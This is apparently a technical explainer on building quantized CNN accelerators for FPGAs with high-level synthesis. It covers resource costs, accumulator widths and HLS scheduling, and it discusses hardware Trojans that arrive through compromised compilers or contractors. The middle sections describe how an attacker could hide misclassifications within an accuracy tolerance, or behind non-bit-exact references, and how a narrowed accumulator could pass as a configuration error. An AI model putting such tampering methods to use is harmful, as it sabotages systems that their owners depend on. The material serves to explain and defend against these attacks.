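# Low-precision CNN accelerators built for FPGAs with high-level synthesis: how they are made and where they can be tampered with

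## The chip, the network and the chain of files between them

A convolutional neural network (CNN) is a program that classifies images. It passes each image through a series of layers, which mostly multiply values by fixed numbers, called weights, and add up the products. A field-programmable gate array (FPGA) is a chip whose logic and wiring are set by a configuration file, called the bitstream, and can be changed by loading another. A CNN accelerator on an FPGA is the network built as a circuit on that chip. Engineers build one when running the network as software on a processor would be too slow or use too much power, for instance in an inspection camera or a car.

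Compilers now generate most of such a circuit through a chain of intermediate files. A person who can alter one of those files can alter what the finished chip computes.

### The chip

Much of the research uses the PYNQ-Z1, a small development board. Its chip, a Zynq 7020 from Xilinx (now part of AMD), combines a dual-core ARM processor with programmable logic. According to Xilinx's *Zynq 7000 SoC Overview* (2018), the programmable logic contains 53,200 look-up tables (LUTs), 106,400 flip-flops, 140 memory blocks (BRAMs) and 220 multiplier blocks (DSPs).

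A LUT is a small truth table with 64 one-bit entries, one for each combination of its six input signals. By filling in the entries, a designer can get any logical function of those signals. A flip-flop stores one bit and takes a new value only when the clock ticks, which lets the circuit carry a result from one clock cycle into the next. Each BRAM holds 36 kilobits, and all the BRAMs on the chip together hold about 630 kilobytes. A DSP, which is built permanently into the silicon, multiplies a 25-bit number by an 18-bit one and adds the product to a 48-bit running total. Programmable wiring connects all of these parts. Chips from other vendors group them differently but, according to *Model Compression and Hardware-Aware Acceleration for Deep Learning on FPGAs* (2026), have the same basic kinds.

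LUTs can also multiply. This takes many LUTs for wide numbers but very few for one-bit numbers, because multiplying two one-bit numbers is a truth table with four rows.

The bitstream fills in all these tables and switches. It loads the signal routing, the settings of the logic blocks and the initial contents of the memories, according to Project X-Ray's *Configuration*, part of an open effort to document the format. A bitstream can therefore carry a network's weights as well as its circuit. The chip loses its configuration when the power goes off and has to load the file again at the next start. AMD's *7 Series FPGAs Configuration User Guide* (2023), which covers the family from which the Zynq's logic derives, states that a complete bitstream has a fixed length for each type of chip, so a circuit with something extra in it produces a file exactly as long as a clean one. The PYNQ-Z1 bitstreams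 processed in *Hardware-Accelerated Line-Rate Bitstream Screening for Secure FPGA Reconfiguration* (Stahle-Smith, Antley and colleagues, 2026) averaged 3.86 megabytes.

On this board the processor starts first. According to Digilent's *PYNQ-Z1 Reference Manual*, a bootloader then reads an image from a microSD card or flash memory, configures the logic with the bitstream in that image, and starts the application. Anyone who can write to the card can replace the circuit, unless the owner has turned on the chip's authentication.

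### The network as arithmetic

A convolutional layer takes a stack of two-dimensional grids of numbers (for the first layer, the red, green and blue values of the image) and produces another stack. To get one output value, the layer lays a small filter over a patch of the input, multiplies each weight in the filter by the number beneath it, and sums the products. With $I_c$ for input grid $c$, $W_{f,c}$ for the weights that filter $f$ applies to that grid and $b_f$ for a constant, the output of filter $f$ at position $(y,x)$ is

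$$O_f(y,x) = b_f + \sum_{c}\sum_{i}\sum_{j} W_{f,c}(i,j)\, I_c(y+i,\,x+j).$$

Each term in the sum is one multiply-accumulate, or MAC. Between convolutions the network applies simple operations, such as setting negative values to zero or keeping only the largest value in each two-by-two square (pooling). The last few layers are fully connected, so every output is a weighted sum of all the inputs, again computed with MACs. The final layer gives one score, or logit, per class, and the network's answer is the class with the highest logit. Changing a few numbers at the very end can therefore change the answer, even though a change deep inside the network may not.

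*FINN-Tro* (Ahmed, Karki and Jungeblut, 2026) uses the PYNQ-Z1 to run a CNN that sorts the 32-by-32-pixel colour images of the CIFAR-10 collection into ten classes. The network has six convolutional and three fully connected layers, and the published layer sizes fit three-by-three filters in every convolution. The second convolution takes in 64 grids and produces 64 grids of 28 by 28 values, or 50,176 values in total. Each value takes 3 × 3 × 64 = 576 MACs, so the layer needs about 28.9 million. That is nearly half of the roughly 59.5 million MACs the whole network needs per image.

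If each of the chip's 220 DSPs performed one MAC per cycle at 100 MHz, the clock rate Ahmed and colleagues used, the chip would classify about 370 images a second. Their unaltered accelerator classified 1,995 a second without using any DSPs. Quantization, which replaces a network's floating-point numbers with integers of a few bits and a scale, made this possible. Their network used binary values, so LUTs could do the multiplying. Binary weights also fit in the chip's BRAM. The network has roughly 1.54 million weights, which take up less than a third of the BRAM at one bit each. They would not fit at 8 bits, and at 32 bits they would need ten times the BRAM available.

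### From trained model to configured chip

Hardware engineers traditionally write at register-transfer level (RTL), in languages such as Verilog, where they specify what each register does in each clock cycle. High-level synthesis (HLS) starts from C or C++ instead. The HLS compiler assigns each operation to a clock cycle and a piece of hardware, then generates the RTL. The engineer guides it with pragmas, which are instructions in the source code, for example to run a loop's iterations in parallel. According to *hls4ml* (Schulte, Ramhorst and colleagues, 2025), the engineer gives up some direct control over the circuit in exchange for a much easier job.

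For neural networks, even the C++ is usually machine-written. FINN and hls4ml, two open-source compilers, read a trained network, rearrange it into a graph of hardware-friendly operations and generate the C++ from templates. The vendor's tools handle the remaining steps. *Machine Learning on Heterogeneous, Edge, and Quantum Hardware for Particle Physics (ML-HEQUPP)* (2026) notes that with hls4ml a user can get a deployable bitstream from a few lines of Python. A user who works this way may never open any of the files in between.

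| File | What it contains | Who usually handles it | What has dropped out of sight since the file before |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained model | Layers and floating-point weights | The machine-learning team | The training images |
| Quantized model | The same layers with small integers and scales | The same team, or the compiler on its behalf | The exact original weights |
| Compiler graph | Hardware operations, with settings for parallelism and precision | FINN or hls4ml, and whoever maintains the installed copy | The original layer structure, after merging and reordering |
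| C++ code | Filled-in templates and pragmas | The compiler's code generator, a hardware engineer or a contractor | The network as a graph; it is now loops and data streams |
| RTL | Registers and operations, cycle by cycle | The HLS compiler | The program's loops and most of its readable structure |
| Netlist | A list of LUTs, flip-flops, BRAMs and DSPs with their connections | The vendor's synthesis tool | The arithmetic; a multiplication may now be a cluster of truth tables |
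| Bitstream | The setting of every table, switch and initial memory cell | The vendor's place-and-route tool, then anyone who delivers or stores the file | Names and connections, behind a proprietary format |
| Configured chip | The running circuit | The operator of the board | The file itself; what remains is behaviour, timing and power, plus readback where the owner allows it |

In a small laboratory, one person may run all of these steps with a single command, while in a company the files can pass through several firms. Either way, meaning is lost in one direction, from the network to the chip, and tampering at one step leaves every earlier file clean. Ahmed and colleagues altered the step that generates the C++ without changing the quantized model or its weights, so an auditor who inspected only the model would have found nothing. Someone who has two neighbouring files can at least compare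 them, but a customer who receives only the bitstream has nothing to compare it with.

### What counts as a hardware Trojan

A hardware Trojan is a malicious change made to a circuit while it is being designed or built. Like most of the literature, *Trojans in Early Design Steps*, by Polian, Becker and Regazzoni, describes a Trojan as having two parts, a trigger and a payload. The trigger is the condition under which the Trojan acts. It can be a rare combination of signals, a particular sequence of inputs, or something physical such as a drop in voltage or the ageing of the chip. The payload is what the Trojan then does, which may be to disable the circuit, change its results or leak information. In an image classifier, for example, the accelerator might behave as its owner expects until it has processed a set number of images (the trigger), and then change the logits (the payload).

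Earlier worries focused on foundries, the factories that make chips. Polian and colleagues thought that threat was overstated. A foundry gains little from sabotaging a customer and can't move its factory if it is caught, and there was no fully documented case when they wrote. Sabotage by the foundry is even less likely with an FPGA, because the foundry makes a blank chip and doesn't know what network the buyer will load. That leaves the people and tools that handle the files: a rogue employee, a supplier of ready-made circuit blocks, or the design software.

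Polian and colleagues considered it unlikely that a large software vendor would sabotage its own tool, because it would lose its market if the sabotage were discovered. They thought it more realistic that an intruder would break into the network of a company that uses the tool and replace one module, or just change the default settings. The vendor's reputation does not protect against this. Anyone can inspect the code of open-source compilers such as FINN and hls4ml, but they can also modify a copy and distribute it.

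Other problems can make an accelerator give wrong answers, or otherwise harm its owner, without being Trojans. A compiler bug, like an active Trojan, makes the chip's output for an image differ from that of a golden reference, a version known to be clean. But the bug wasn't designed to evade tests, so ordinary test images have a fair chance of exposing it, whereas a Trojan's author picks a trigger that those images are unlikely to activate. Faults in a working chip, such as a flipped bit in a stored weight, also make the outputs differ. An attacker can cause such flips on purpose. Doing so is malicious, but it disturbs a sound circuit and doesn't require an altered design.

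An attacker who uses an adversarial input changes only the image, so the chip and the reference model give the same wrong answer. Comparing the two also won't reveal that someone has trained the network to give wrong outputs on a secret pattern, because the chip reproduces the fault. Polian and colleagues identified the equivalent problem in ordinary chip design, where a Trojan written into the specification is nearly impossible to detect because no trusted reference exists.

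Theft exposes an accelerator's design but doesn't change what it computes. AMD warns that a competitor can capture a bitstream as it loads and copy the design. Ahmed and colleagues cite work in which Lomet and others recovered design details of FINN accelerators, including the number of bits in use, with over 95% accuracy from the chip's power consumption alone.

### Where the question came from

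Kim, Grady and colleagues presented *FPGA-Based CNN Inference Accelerator Synthesized from Multi-Threaded C Software* at a conference in 2017 and published it in 2018. They wrote that it was unclear which kind of chip would prevail for running CNNs, but they thought the pace of research favoured FPGAs. Other groups had just reported good accuracy with 2-bit numbers. On an FPGA, a designer can make the data paths exactly as wide as the network needs, while a graphics processor or a custom chip has fixed widths that must serve many uses. If later research supports a different number format, the owner can load a new circuit. HLS makes the redesign practical because engineers can write and debug it as software. Kim and colleagues supported their argument by generating an 8-bit accelerator from C.

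Kim and colleagues did not address security. *SoWaF* (Odetola and Hasan, 2021) cites them for these same advantages, but warns that companies in a hurry often outsource the mapping of a trained CNN onto hardware to unvetted third parties. The contractor may return source code for a circuit block, or only a bitstream, in which a malicious addition is very hard to find. The paper gives no figures to support "often". In its scenario, the owner still receives a Trojan even though they keep the first and last layers of the network secret and give the contractor only the middle layers and a set of validation data. Odetola and Hasan built the Trojan to show that this could be done.

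Keeping the work in-house does not rule out tampering either. In the threat that Ahmed and colleagues studied five years later, the customer hires no contractor and never hands over the model or the training data, but uses a compiler that comes from outside.

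## Choosing how many bits to use

Before a compiler can generate the circuit, someone has to decide how many bits each number in the network gets. That decision largely determines the circuit's size. It also determines how closely the finished chip's outputs should match the model's, which matters later when the chip is checked for tampering.

### Turning real numbers into small integers

A trained network normally stores its weights as 32-bit floating-point numbers. The values that pass from one layer to the next, called activations, start out in the same format. Quantization replaces each real number $x$ with an integer $q$, and many of these integers share one scale $s$:

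$$q = \mathrm{clip}\big(\mathrm{round}(x/s) + z;\ q_{\min},\ q_{\max}\big), \qquad \hat{x} = s\,(q - z).$$

The scale is the size of one step, and the zero point $z$ is the integer that represents real zero. Clipping replaces any value outside the available range with the nearest limit. With $b$ bits, signed integers range from $-2^{b-1}$ to $2^{b-1}-1$ and unsigned ones from 0 to $2^b-1$. The hardware in effect computes with $\hat{x}$, which differs from $x$ by the rounding or clipping error.

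*SIRA* (Umuroglu, Berganski and colleagues, 2025) gives a common formula for the scale, which divides the largest magnitude in the layer by $2^{b-1}-1$, where $b$ is the number of bits. If a layer has 4-bit signed weights and the largest is 0.7, the scale is 0.7/7 = 0.1. A weight of 0.34 then becomes the integer 3, which the chip treats as 0.3. One outlier of 2.1 would triple the scale, and every weight with a magnitude below 0.15 would round to zero. For this reason, designers often give each filter its own scale. They usually set the zero point of the weights to 0, because any other value adds terms to every sum.

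In a fixed-point format the scale is a power of two, so the circuit can rescale a result by shifting its bits, without a multiplier. An 8-bit number with six fractional bits, for example, counts in steps of 1/64 from −2 to just under 2. Designers can also restrict the weights to powers of two, so that every multiplication becomes a shift. Ternary weights can only be −1, 0 or 1, and binary weights only −1 or 1. The hls4ml compiler supports all of these, according to Schulte and colleagues.

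Simple scales reduce accuracy, and the loss is larger with fewer bits. Umuroglu and colleagues trained ResNet-8, a small CNN, to sort CIFAR-100 images into 100 classes. In floating point, its accuracy was 70.5%. With 4-bit weights and activations, it was 69.8% using a single power-of-two scale for each layer's weights and 70.5% using a floating-point scale for each filter. At 3 bits, the accuracies were 67.7% and 70.1%, respectively.

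An engineer can quantize a network after training, using a few sample inputs to set the scales. This is quick, and *FINN-R* (Blott, Preusser and colleagues, 2018) reports that going to 8 bits this way has little or no effect on accuracy, but it strongly recommends retraining below 8 bits. In quantization-aware training, the software rounds and clips the numbers on every forward pass, so the network learns weights that still work after rounding. Rounding has a slope of zero almost everywhere, which would stop the weights from updating, so the software treats the slope as one during the backward pass.

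Training can also choose the number of bits. High Granularity Quantization (HGQ), which *LEAF* (2026) uses to fit a transformer onto an FPGA, gives every weight and activation its own bit width and adds an estimate of the circuit's size to the training loss. A weight whose bit width reaches zero disappears from the circuit. Schulte and colleagues used HGQ on a small fully connected network that identifies the origin of particle jets. Accepting 75.9% accuracy instead of 76.9% cut the finished design from 13,303 LUTs and 55 DSPs to 3,044 LUTs and 15 DSPs.

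### What a bit costs in logic

To multiply a $W$-bit weight by an $A$-bit activation, a circuit forms $W \times A$ one-bit products, shifts each according to its place value, and adds them up. An 8-by-8-bit multiplication needs 64 one-bit products, a 4-by-4-bit one 16, and a 2-by-2-bit one 4. Blott and colleagues therefore expected the number of LUTs needed for a sum of $N$ products to grow with $N \cdot W \cdot A$. They synthesized such sums for widths of one to three bits and found that the growth was almost linear. The HLS version of the circuit used about 45% more LUTs than the hand-written one. For the complete unit that computes a layer, their formula could be off by up to 30%.

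Binary numbers also let the circuit work without multipliers. It stores −1 as the bit 0 and +1 as the bit 1. The product of two such numbers is +1 exactly when their bits match, so the circuit can compute it with an XNOR gate, which outputs 1 when its two inputs match and 0 otherwise. To add up $K$ products, the circuit counts the matches $m$ and computes $2m - K$. The second convolution of the network from *FINN-Tro* sums 576 products for each output value, so 300 matches would give 600 − 576 = 24.

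The shortcut only works if the activations are binary too. With wider activations, a weight of −1 requires the circuit to negate the activation, and Blott and colleagues measured 35% more LUTs than for weights of 0 and 1. Ternary weights needed another 20%, and full 2-bit weights 20% on top of that.

Counting bits can also lower accuracy. *BitLogic* (2026) trains networks made of small logic functions to recognize handwritten digits and compares two kinds of final layer. One only counts bits, and the other multiplies by 8-bit weights in DSPs. In the widest network, the counting layer reached 97.1% accuracy and the multiplying layer 97.8%. In the narrowest, they reached 91.1% and 95.8%, and the multiplying layer needed 39 DSPs.

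### What a bit costs in DSPs and memory

The width of a DSP is fixed in silicon, so using slightly narrower numbers may not reduce DSP use. *Quantum Data Processing Unit for Neutral-Atom Quantum Computers* (2026) reports that reducing a network from 18 bits to 12 lowered HLS estimates of BRAM use by 30%, LUTs by 22% and flip-flops by 20%, while accuracy held at about 90%. DSP use fell by only 11%, because a 12-bit multiplication still occupies a DSP.

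One way around this is to build the multipliers from LUTs. At 8 bits or fewer, they can run about as fast as DSPs, according to *Energy Efficient LSTM Accelerators for Embedded FPGAs through Parameterised Architecture Design* (2026). Large FPGAs have around a million LUTs but only one to three thousand DSPs, so *Rethink the Role of Neural Decoders in Quantum Error Correction* (2026) uses large arrays of 4-bit LUT multipliers. LUTs then became the main limit on that design instead of DSPs.

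Another way is to pack several small multiplications into one DSP. If two numbers $a_0$ and $a_1$ both have to be multiplied by $b$, the circuit can place them far apart in one wide word:

$$(a_0 + 2^L a_1)\cdot b = a_0 b + 2^L a_1 b.$$

With $a_0 = 3$, $a_1 = 5$, $b = 7$ and $L = 8$, the DSP multiplies 1,283 by 7 and gets 8,981. The lowest eight bits hold $3 \times 7 = 21$, and the bits above them hold $5 \times 7 = 35$. With negative numbers, the sign of a lower number spills into the one above it. *Arithmetic Packing on Wide Integer Datapaths in DSP Primitives* (Bornträger, Fleming and colleagues, 2026) collects the sign bits in a second word and subtracts that word with an adder already in the DSP, so the correction uses no LUTs.

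Packing fits more operations into each DSP as the numbers get smaller. Bornträger and colleagues fit two 8-bit MACs into a DSP per clock cycle, and an earlier Xilinx method fits four 4-bit ones. For convolutions, Bornträger and colleagues also pack the multiplier's second input, so that some of the products are added inside the multiplier. They applied this to the first three convolutional layers of UltraNet, a 4-bit object detector. The whole design went from 586 DSPs to 422 and from about 63,000 LUTs to 50,000, and it still processed 636 images a second.

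Memory use grows in steps of whole blocks. Blott and colleagues count blocks 512 words deep and 36 bits wide, each half of one BRAM on the PYNQ-Z1. The second convolution has 36,864 weights. If the circuit works on 16 filters at once and reads 32 weights per filter in every clock cycle, one-bit weights make each filter's word 32 bits wide. Each word fits in one block, so the layer takes 16 blocks, most of them nearly empty. At 2 bits it takes 32 blocks. At 8 bits each word is 256 bits wide and needs eight blocks side by side, so the layer takes 128 blocks, nearly half the chip's memory.

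### What accuracy the bits buy

Umuroglu and colleagues built four networks with FINN for a larger chip, a Zynq UltraScale+. The resource figures come from synthesis, and the speeds assume a 200 MHz clock.

| Network and images | Bits for most weights and activations | Accuracy | LUTs | DSPs | BRAMs | Images per second |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three fully connected layers, handwritten digits | 2 | 96.6% | 33,146 | 0 | 0 | 5.79 million |
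| CNN, CIFAR-10 | 2 | 88.8% | 118,149 | 0 | 152 | 22,310 |
| ResNet-8, CIFAR-100 | 3 | 70.1% | 271,129 | 58 | 334 | 12,876 |
| MobileNet-v1, ImageNet (1,000 classes) | 4 | 70.0% | 106,265 | 365 | 572 | 498 |

The table shows that 2 to 4 bits are enough for useful image classifiers, although ResNet-8 and MobileNet-v1 keep 8 bits in their first and last layers, where rounding reduces accuracy most. The LUT column doesn't show how many LUTs each extra bit requires, because the four designs do very different amounts of work in parallel and the 4-bit network does much of its multiplying in DSPs.

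Comparing bit widths on one network gives a better idea of how much accuracy drops with fewer bits. Umuroglu and colleagues cite results by Bosio and others for ResNet-8 on CIFAR-10 with power-of-two scales, where accuracy was 88.7% at 8 bits and 86.9% at 4 bits.

Using fewer bits does not by itself make a circuit faster, but it can leave room for more parallel multipliers. In *Benchmarking Quantized Neural Networks on FPGAs with FINN*, Ducasse, Cotret and colleagues (2021) ran a fully connected network on the PYNQ-Z1 with 2, 3 and 4 bits. With the same number of multipliers, all three versions processed about 96,500 images a second. The 3-bit version had room for four times as many multipliers, which raised its speed to about 373,000 images a second, but the 4-bit version with that many no longer fitted on the chip. They concluded that 3 bits was the best compromise. Their claim that longer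 training closes the accuracy gap is less well supported, because they compared a 2-bit network trained for 100 passes over the data with an 8-bit one trained for 40.

### How wide the running total must be

A layer adds up its products in a register called the accumulator, which has to be much wider than the inputs and weights. An unsigned 8-bit input can be as high as 255, and a signed 8-bit weight can be as low as −128. The second convolution adds 576 products, so the total can reach a magnitude of 576 × 255 × 128, or about 18.8 million. A signed 25-bit register can hold magnitudes only up to about 16.8 million, so the accumulator needs 26 bits.

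| Inputs and weights | Largest magnitude of the total | Signed bits needed |
|---|---|---|
| 8-bit | 18,800,640 | 26 |
| 4-bit | 69,120 | 18 |
| 2-bit | 3,456 | 13 |
| Binary (−1 and 1) | 576 | 11 |

Colbert, Pappalardo and Petri-Koenig (2023), in *A2Q*, give a general bound for $K$ products of $N$-bit unsigned inputs and $M$-bit signed weights. The accumulator width $P$ is safe if

$$P \ge \alpha + \log_2(1 + 2^{-\alpha}) + 1, \qquad \alpha = \log_2 K + N + M - 1.$$

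For the 8-bit layer this again gives 26 bits. It can overestimate slightly because it treats the largest input as $2^N$ instead of $2^N - 1$, and for the 2-bit layer it gives 14 bits where 13 are enough.

If the accumulator is too narrow, the total wraps around. In a 25-bit register, a total of 17 million would become about −16.6 million, turning a strong positive response into a strong negative one. A circuit can instead hold the total at the largest value the register allows. That does less damage but needs extra logic, and the result can depend on the order in which the circuit adds the products.

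Colbert and colleagues tried both on a one-layer digit classifier that needed a 19-bit accumulator to guarantee no overflow. As they narrowed the accumulator below that, overflows rapidly became more frequent, the errors in the logits grew and accuracy fell. Holding the total at the limit reduced the harm but didn't eliminate it.

Overflow is also a security concern because it depends on the input. An accumulator that is a bit or two too narrow fails only on images that produce an unusually high total, and someone who finds the fault could easily mistake a deliberately altered width for a configuration error. Schulte and colleagues describe an automatic setting in hls4ml that picks a conservative width, but users can still set their own.

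The bound above assumes the worst possible weights. Once training ends the weights are known, and a tighter condition applies:

$$2^N \sum_i |w_i| \le 2^{P-1} - 1.$$

Accumulator-aware quantization (A2Q) enforces this condition during training. The designer first picks the accumulator width. The software then represents each filter's weights as a direction and a total magnitude, and caps the magnitude so that the condition holds. It rounds every weight toward zero so that rounding can't push the total over the cap. Because the condition limits the sum of all the weights' magnitudes, no partial total can overflow either, regardless of the image or the order in which the circuit adds.

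With 8-bit unsigned inputs and a 16-bit accumulator, the cap limits the absolute values of a filter's integer weights to a sum of 127. A filter in the second convolution has 576 weights, so at least 449 of them must be zero. Colbert and colleagues tested two image classifiers and two networks that sharpen images, using 5- to 8-bit weights and activations. The networks kept 99.2% of their floating-point performance on average, with up to 92% of the weights at zero. By the FINN compiler's estimates, the designs used up to 2.3 times fewer LUTs than versions with 32-bit accumulators. The guarantee against overflow covers only the trained weights, so changing a weight can break it.

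Much of that saving comes from not using 32-bit accumulators, which a designer can do without A2Q. Removing single bits from the accumulator saves less. *Quantized Neural Networks for Low-Precision Accumulation with Guaranteed Overflow Avoidance* (Colbert, Pappalardo and Petri-Koenig, 2023) reports results for a small layer synthesized for the PYNQ-Z2, a sister board of the PYNQ-Z1. Each bit removed saved 1.5 to 2.1% of the LUTs with 8-bit data, and only 0.2% with 3-bit data.

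Umuroglu and colleagues get narrower accumulators without retraining. Their software goes through a finished network layer by layer and calculates the lowest and highest value that each number can take. The resulting accumulators were on average 22% narrower than those sized from data types alone. They also found channels that produce the same output for every possible image, including ten in one layer of MobileNet-v1. A designer could remove these channels without changing the network's output.

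### Activations as comparisons

After the accumulator, the network adds constants, multiplies by scales, sets negative values to zero and rounds the result back to a few bits. Implemented literally, these steps require multiplying wide or even floating-point numbers, which can take more resources than a convolution on few-bit numbers. Umuroglu and colleagues cite an estimate that such operations take nearly 89% of the energy in a MobileNet-v2 with 1-bit weights and activations.

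FINN can replace the whole chain with comparisons. The output has only a few possible values and never falls as the accumulator's total rises, so all that matters is where it steps up. For an $n$-bit output there are at most $2^n - 1$ such steps, and the compiler stores their positions as thresholds $\Theta_i$. The output is the number of thresholds that the total $x$ has reached:

$$f(x) = \sum_{i=1}^{2^n-1} [\,x \ge \Theta_i\,].$$

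If the thresholds of a 2-bit activation are 10, 50 and 90, a total of 63 gives the output 2. A binary activation needs only one threshold. Since the total is always an integer, the compiler can round each threshold up to the next integer without changing any output. The thresholds incorporate the scales exactly.

The number of thresholds roughly doubles with every extra bit. Ducasse and colleagues saw memory use jump for this reason when they used more than 7 bits, and their 8-bit network did not fit on the PYNQ-Z1. A binary search cuts the comparators needed for a 3-bit output from seven to three, but the circuit still has to store every threshold.

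Umuroglu and colleagues measured how many LUTs thresholds use at different output widths. For 256 channels with their own thresholds and 24-bit totals, a 2-bit output took 535 LUTs, a 4-bit output 1,947 and an 8-bit output 24,991. Doing the arithmetic in 16-bit fixed point instead took between about 3,300 and 4,000 LUTs at all three widths. Thresholds therefore use far fewer LUTs up to 4 bits, but at 8 bits a designer has a strong reason to switch to fixed-point arithmetic, even though it is not exact. Umuroglu and colleagues accepted a loss of up to 1.5 percentage points of accuracy when they switched.

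### What an accuracy tolerance lets through

Quantization changes some of a model's answers, so a buyer comparing the accelerator with the original floating-point model has to allow for some difference. Suppose the contract allows accuracy to fall by up to two percentage points. The CIFAR-10 test set has 10,000 images, 1,000 in each class, so the allowance is 200 images. If rounding alone uses up 90 of them, as the switch to fixed-point scales did for the 2-bit CNN of Umuroglu and colleagues, an attacker has 110 left. The attacker could then make about one truck in nine be classified as a car, without needing a trigger, and the accelerator would still pass.

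Two accelerators with the same accuracy can also disagree on hundreds of images, because accuracy reflects only the total number of correct answers. It doesn't change when one wrong answer replaces another, and images that rounding happens to correct can offset images misclassified because of tampering.

The owner can avoid this problem by quantizing the model in software, measuring the loss of accuracy and deciding whether it is acceptable before any hardware exists. The quantized model then becomes the reference. The hardware has to be bit-exact, giving the same output bits as the reference for the same input, so any differing bit needs an explanation. According to Schulte and colleagues, recent versions of hls4ml can work out the precision of every intermediate value so that a fully quantized model converts bit for bit. Models trained with HGQ always convert this way, within the limits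 of floating-point representation. FINN's thresholds also preserve the result bit for bit.

Some ways of saving area make it harder to detect tampering by comparing the accelerator's outputs with a software reference. Bornträger and colleagues mention a method that packs so many products into a DSP that the results are only approximate. Accumulators that stop at a limit and scales rounded after training also change a few outputs. A team can still use any of these if its software reference reproduces the same errors in the same order. Otherwise, a tampered output looks like another rounding error.

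## How high-level synthesis turns C code into a circuit

Once the number formats are chosen, the HLS compiler can turn the C or C++ code into hardware. The code gives the order of the operations but not the clock cycle in which each one runs, so the compiler has to work that out.

### One convolution loop, step by step

Applying a three-by-three filter to one patch of one input grid takes nine MACs. With 8-bit weights and pixels, the C code could look like this:

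```c
int patch(int8_t w[9], int8_t x[9]) {
    int sum = 0;
    for (int k = 0; k < 9; k++)
        sum += w[k] * x[k];
    return sum;
}
```

The compiler starts by parsing the code into simple operations, such as loads, multiplications and additions. According to AMD's *Understanding High-Level Synthesis Scheduling and Binding* (2026), it also removes code that has no effect and calculates constants in advance. The compiler can also move operations. In AMD's *Extracting Control Logic and Implementing I/O Ports Example* (2021), a loop calculates `a*x + b + c` three times, and the compiler adds `b` and `c` only once, before the loop starts.

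An `int` usually has 32 bits, which is more than this loop needs. The counter `k` never exceeds 9, so four bits are enough. The nine products add up to at most 147,456, which fits in 19 signed bits. Compilers find such limits by range analysis. Gort and Anderson, in *Range and Bitmask Analysis for Hardware Optimization in High-Level Synthesis*, combined it with an analysis of individual bits. After a left shift by two places, for example, the two lowest bits are always 0 and need no hardware. Together, the two methods reduced circuit area by 9% on average in their benchmarks. Adding the ranges seen in test runs raised the reduction to 34%, but widths chosen that way are safe only if no later input produces a larger value than the tests did. Range analysis can fail to bound a sum that grows inside a loop, so it is safer to declare the accumulator's width in the code.

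The compiler then schedules the operations into clock cycles. Everything it assigns to one cycle has to finish before the clock ticks. A schedule like the one in AMD's loop example takes three cycles per pass. In the first cycle, the circuit sends an address to the memories and increments the counter. In the second, the memories return a weight and a pixel. In the third, the circuit multiplies them and adds the product to the sum. With one cycle of setup, nine passes take 1 + 9 × 3 = 28 cycles.

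The compiler doesn't yet know how long the wires will be, so it reserves part of each cycle for delays. *Native FPGA Hard-Block Implementation from High-Level Synthesis* (Bouaziz, Elshenawy and colleagues, 2026) gives the default reserve in AMD's tool as 27%. At 300 MHz, that leaves 2.43 of the 3.33 nanoseconds in a cycle. A floating-point addition inside one of the DSPs on the paper's chip needs 2.83 nanoseconds, so the compiler added a register outside the DSP. Lowering the reserve to 15% made the extra register unnecessary. A single number in a settings file can therefore move registers throughout the design. *Development of a real-time FPGA-based CNN trigger operating on full-granularity calorimeter images* (2026) describes a CNN for a particle detector that was instead scheduled for a 4.5-nanosecond cycle and run at 5. The finished circuit met its timing with 0.087 nanoseconds to spare.

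In the binding step, the compiler assigns each operation to a piece of hardware. The nine multiplications happen in different cycles, so they can share one multiplier. Sharing requires multiplexers, switches that select the right inputs. Gort and Anderson cite evidence that on FPGAs these use so much hardware that sharing brings little benefit. Binding can also combine operations, as in AMD's *Scheduling and Binding Example* (2026), where the compiler puts a multiplication and one of the two additions that follow into the same DSP.

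Finally, the compiler generates a finite-state machine, a small circuit that tracks the current step and switches registers and memories on at the right moment. This loop needs four states, one for setup and one for each cycle of a pass. The compiler writes the state machine, the arithmetic and the circuit's external connections as RTL.

### What pragmas change

A designer can make the loop faster without touching the arithmetic. A pipelining pragma lets a new pass begin before the previous one has finished. If one pass takes $L$ cycles and a new one can start every $II$ cycles, where $II$ is the initiation interval, then $N$ passes take

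$$L + II\,(N-1)$$

cycles. For the convolution loop with an interval of 1, that is 3 + 8 = 11, or 12 with setup, and the circuit still has only one multiplier. An interval of 1 isn't always possible. Each pass needs the sum from the one before, so if an addition took four cycles, as it might in floating point, a new pass could start only every four cycles. According to LegUp's *User Guide*, the documentation of another HLS compiler, the tool tries for an interval of 1 and otherwise looks for the smallest that works.

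Unrolling copies the loop body so that one pass handles several products. If each pass handles three, only three passes remain, but each needs three weights and three pixels. A BRAM has two ports and can deliver at most two values per cycle, so reading takes two cycles and the interval rises to 2. Array partitioning fixes this by spreading each array over several memories.

| Version of the loop | Cycles per output value | Multipliers | Separate memories |
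|---|---|---|---|
| As written | 28 | 1 | 2 |
| Pipelined | 12 | 1 | 2 |
| Pipelined, unrolled by three | 9 | 2 | 2 |
| The same, each array in three memories | 6 | 3 | 6 |
| Fully unrolled, each array in nine memories | 3 | 9 | 18 |

These counts assume that all the additions in a pass fit into one cycle. At a high clock rate, adding nine products would take a few more cycles, but with pipelining, the fully unrolled version could still accept a new patch every cycle.

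Mousouliotis and Keramidas (2026), in *A Parameterizable Convolution Accelerator for Embedded Deep Learning Applications*, measured the effect of parallelism on an 8-bit accelerator that they could reconfigure by editing a C header file. At 100 MHz, doubling the number of multiplications per cycle from 256 to 512 increased the number of DSPs from 138 to 266, LUTs from 37,784 to 47,440 and BRAMs from 123 to 187. The time taken by the convolutions of VGG-16, a large image classifier, fell from 648 to 348 milliseconds. For the much smaller SqueezeNet, it fell only from 24.8 to 22.1 milliseconds, probably because moving data takes up more of the time.

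When the layers of a network run at the same time and pass data along, the slowest layer limits how often the network can accept a new input. *Real-Time Detection of Charge Jumps in Superconducting Qubits* (2026) reports HLS estimates for a small CNN with four convolutional layers. One input takes 3,198 cycles to pass through, and the network can accept another after at most 3,170. The slowest convolution takes up to 3,169 cycles and the output layers take 11, so unrolling the output layers further would save almost no time.

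### An accelerator made from 20 threads

Kim and colleagues used LegUp to build a complete accelerator from about 5,600 lines of C. Their program has 20 threads, which are parts that run at the same time. LegUp turns each thread into its own circuit and connects the circuits with hardware queues. A typical thread is an endless loop that takes data from one queue, computes with it and puts the result into another. Once pipelined, its circuit can accept new data every clock cycle.

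The threads come in five types, with four copies of each. One type fetches data and controls the others, one multiplies, one accumulates, one handles pooling and the zeros around image borders, and one writes results to memory. The accelerator is on an Intel Arria 10 chip, and a processor on the same chip sends it instructions for each layer.

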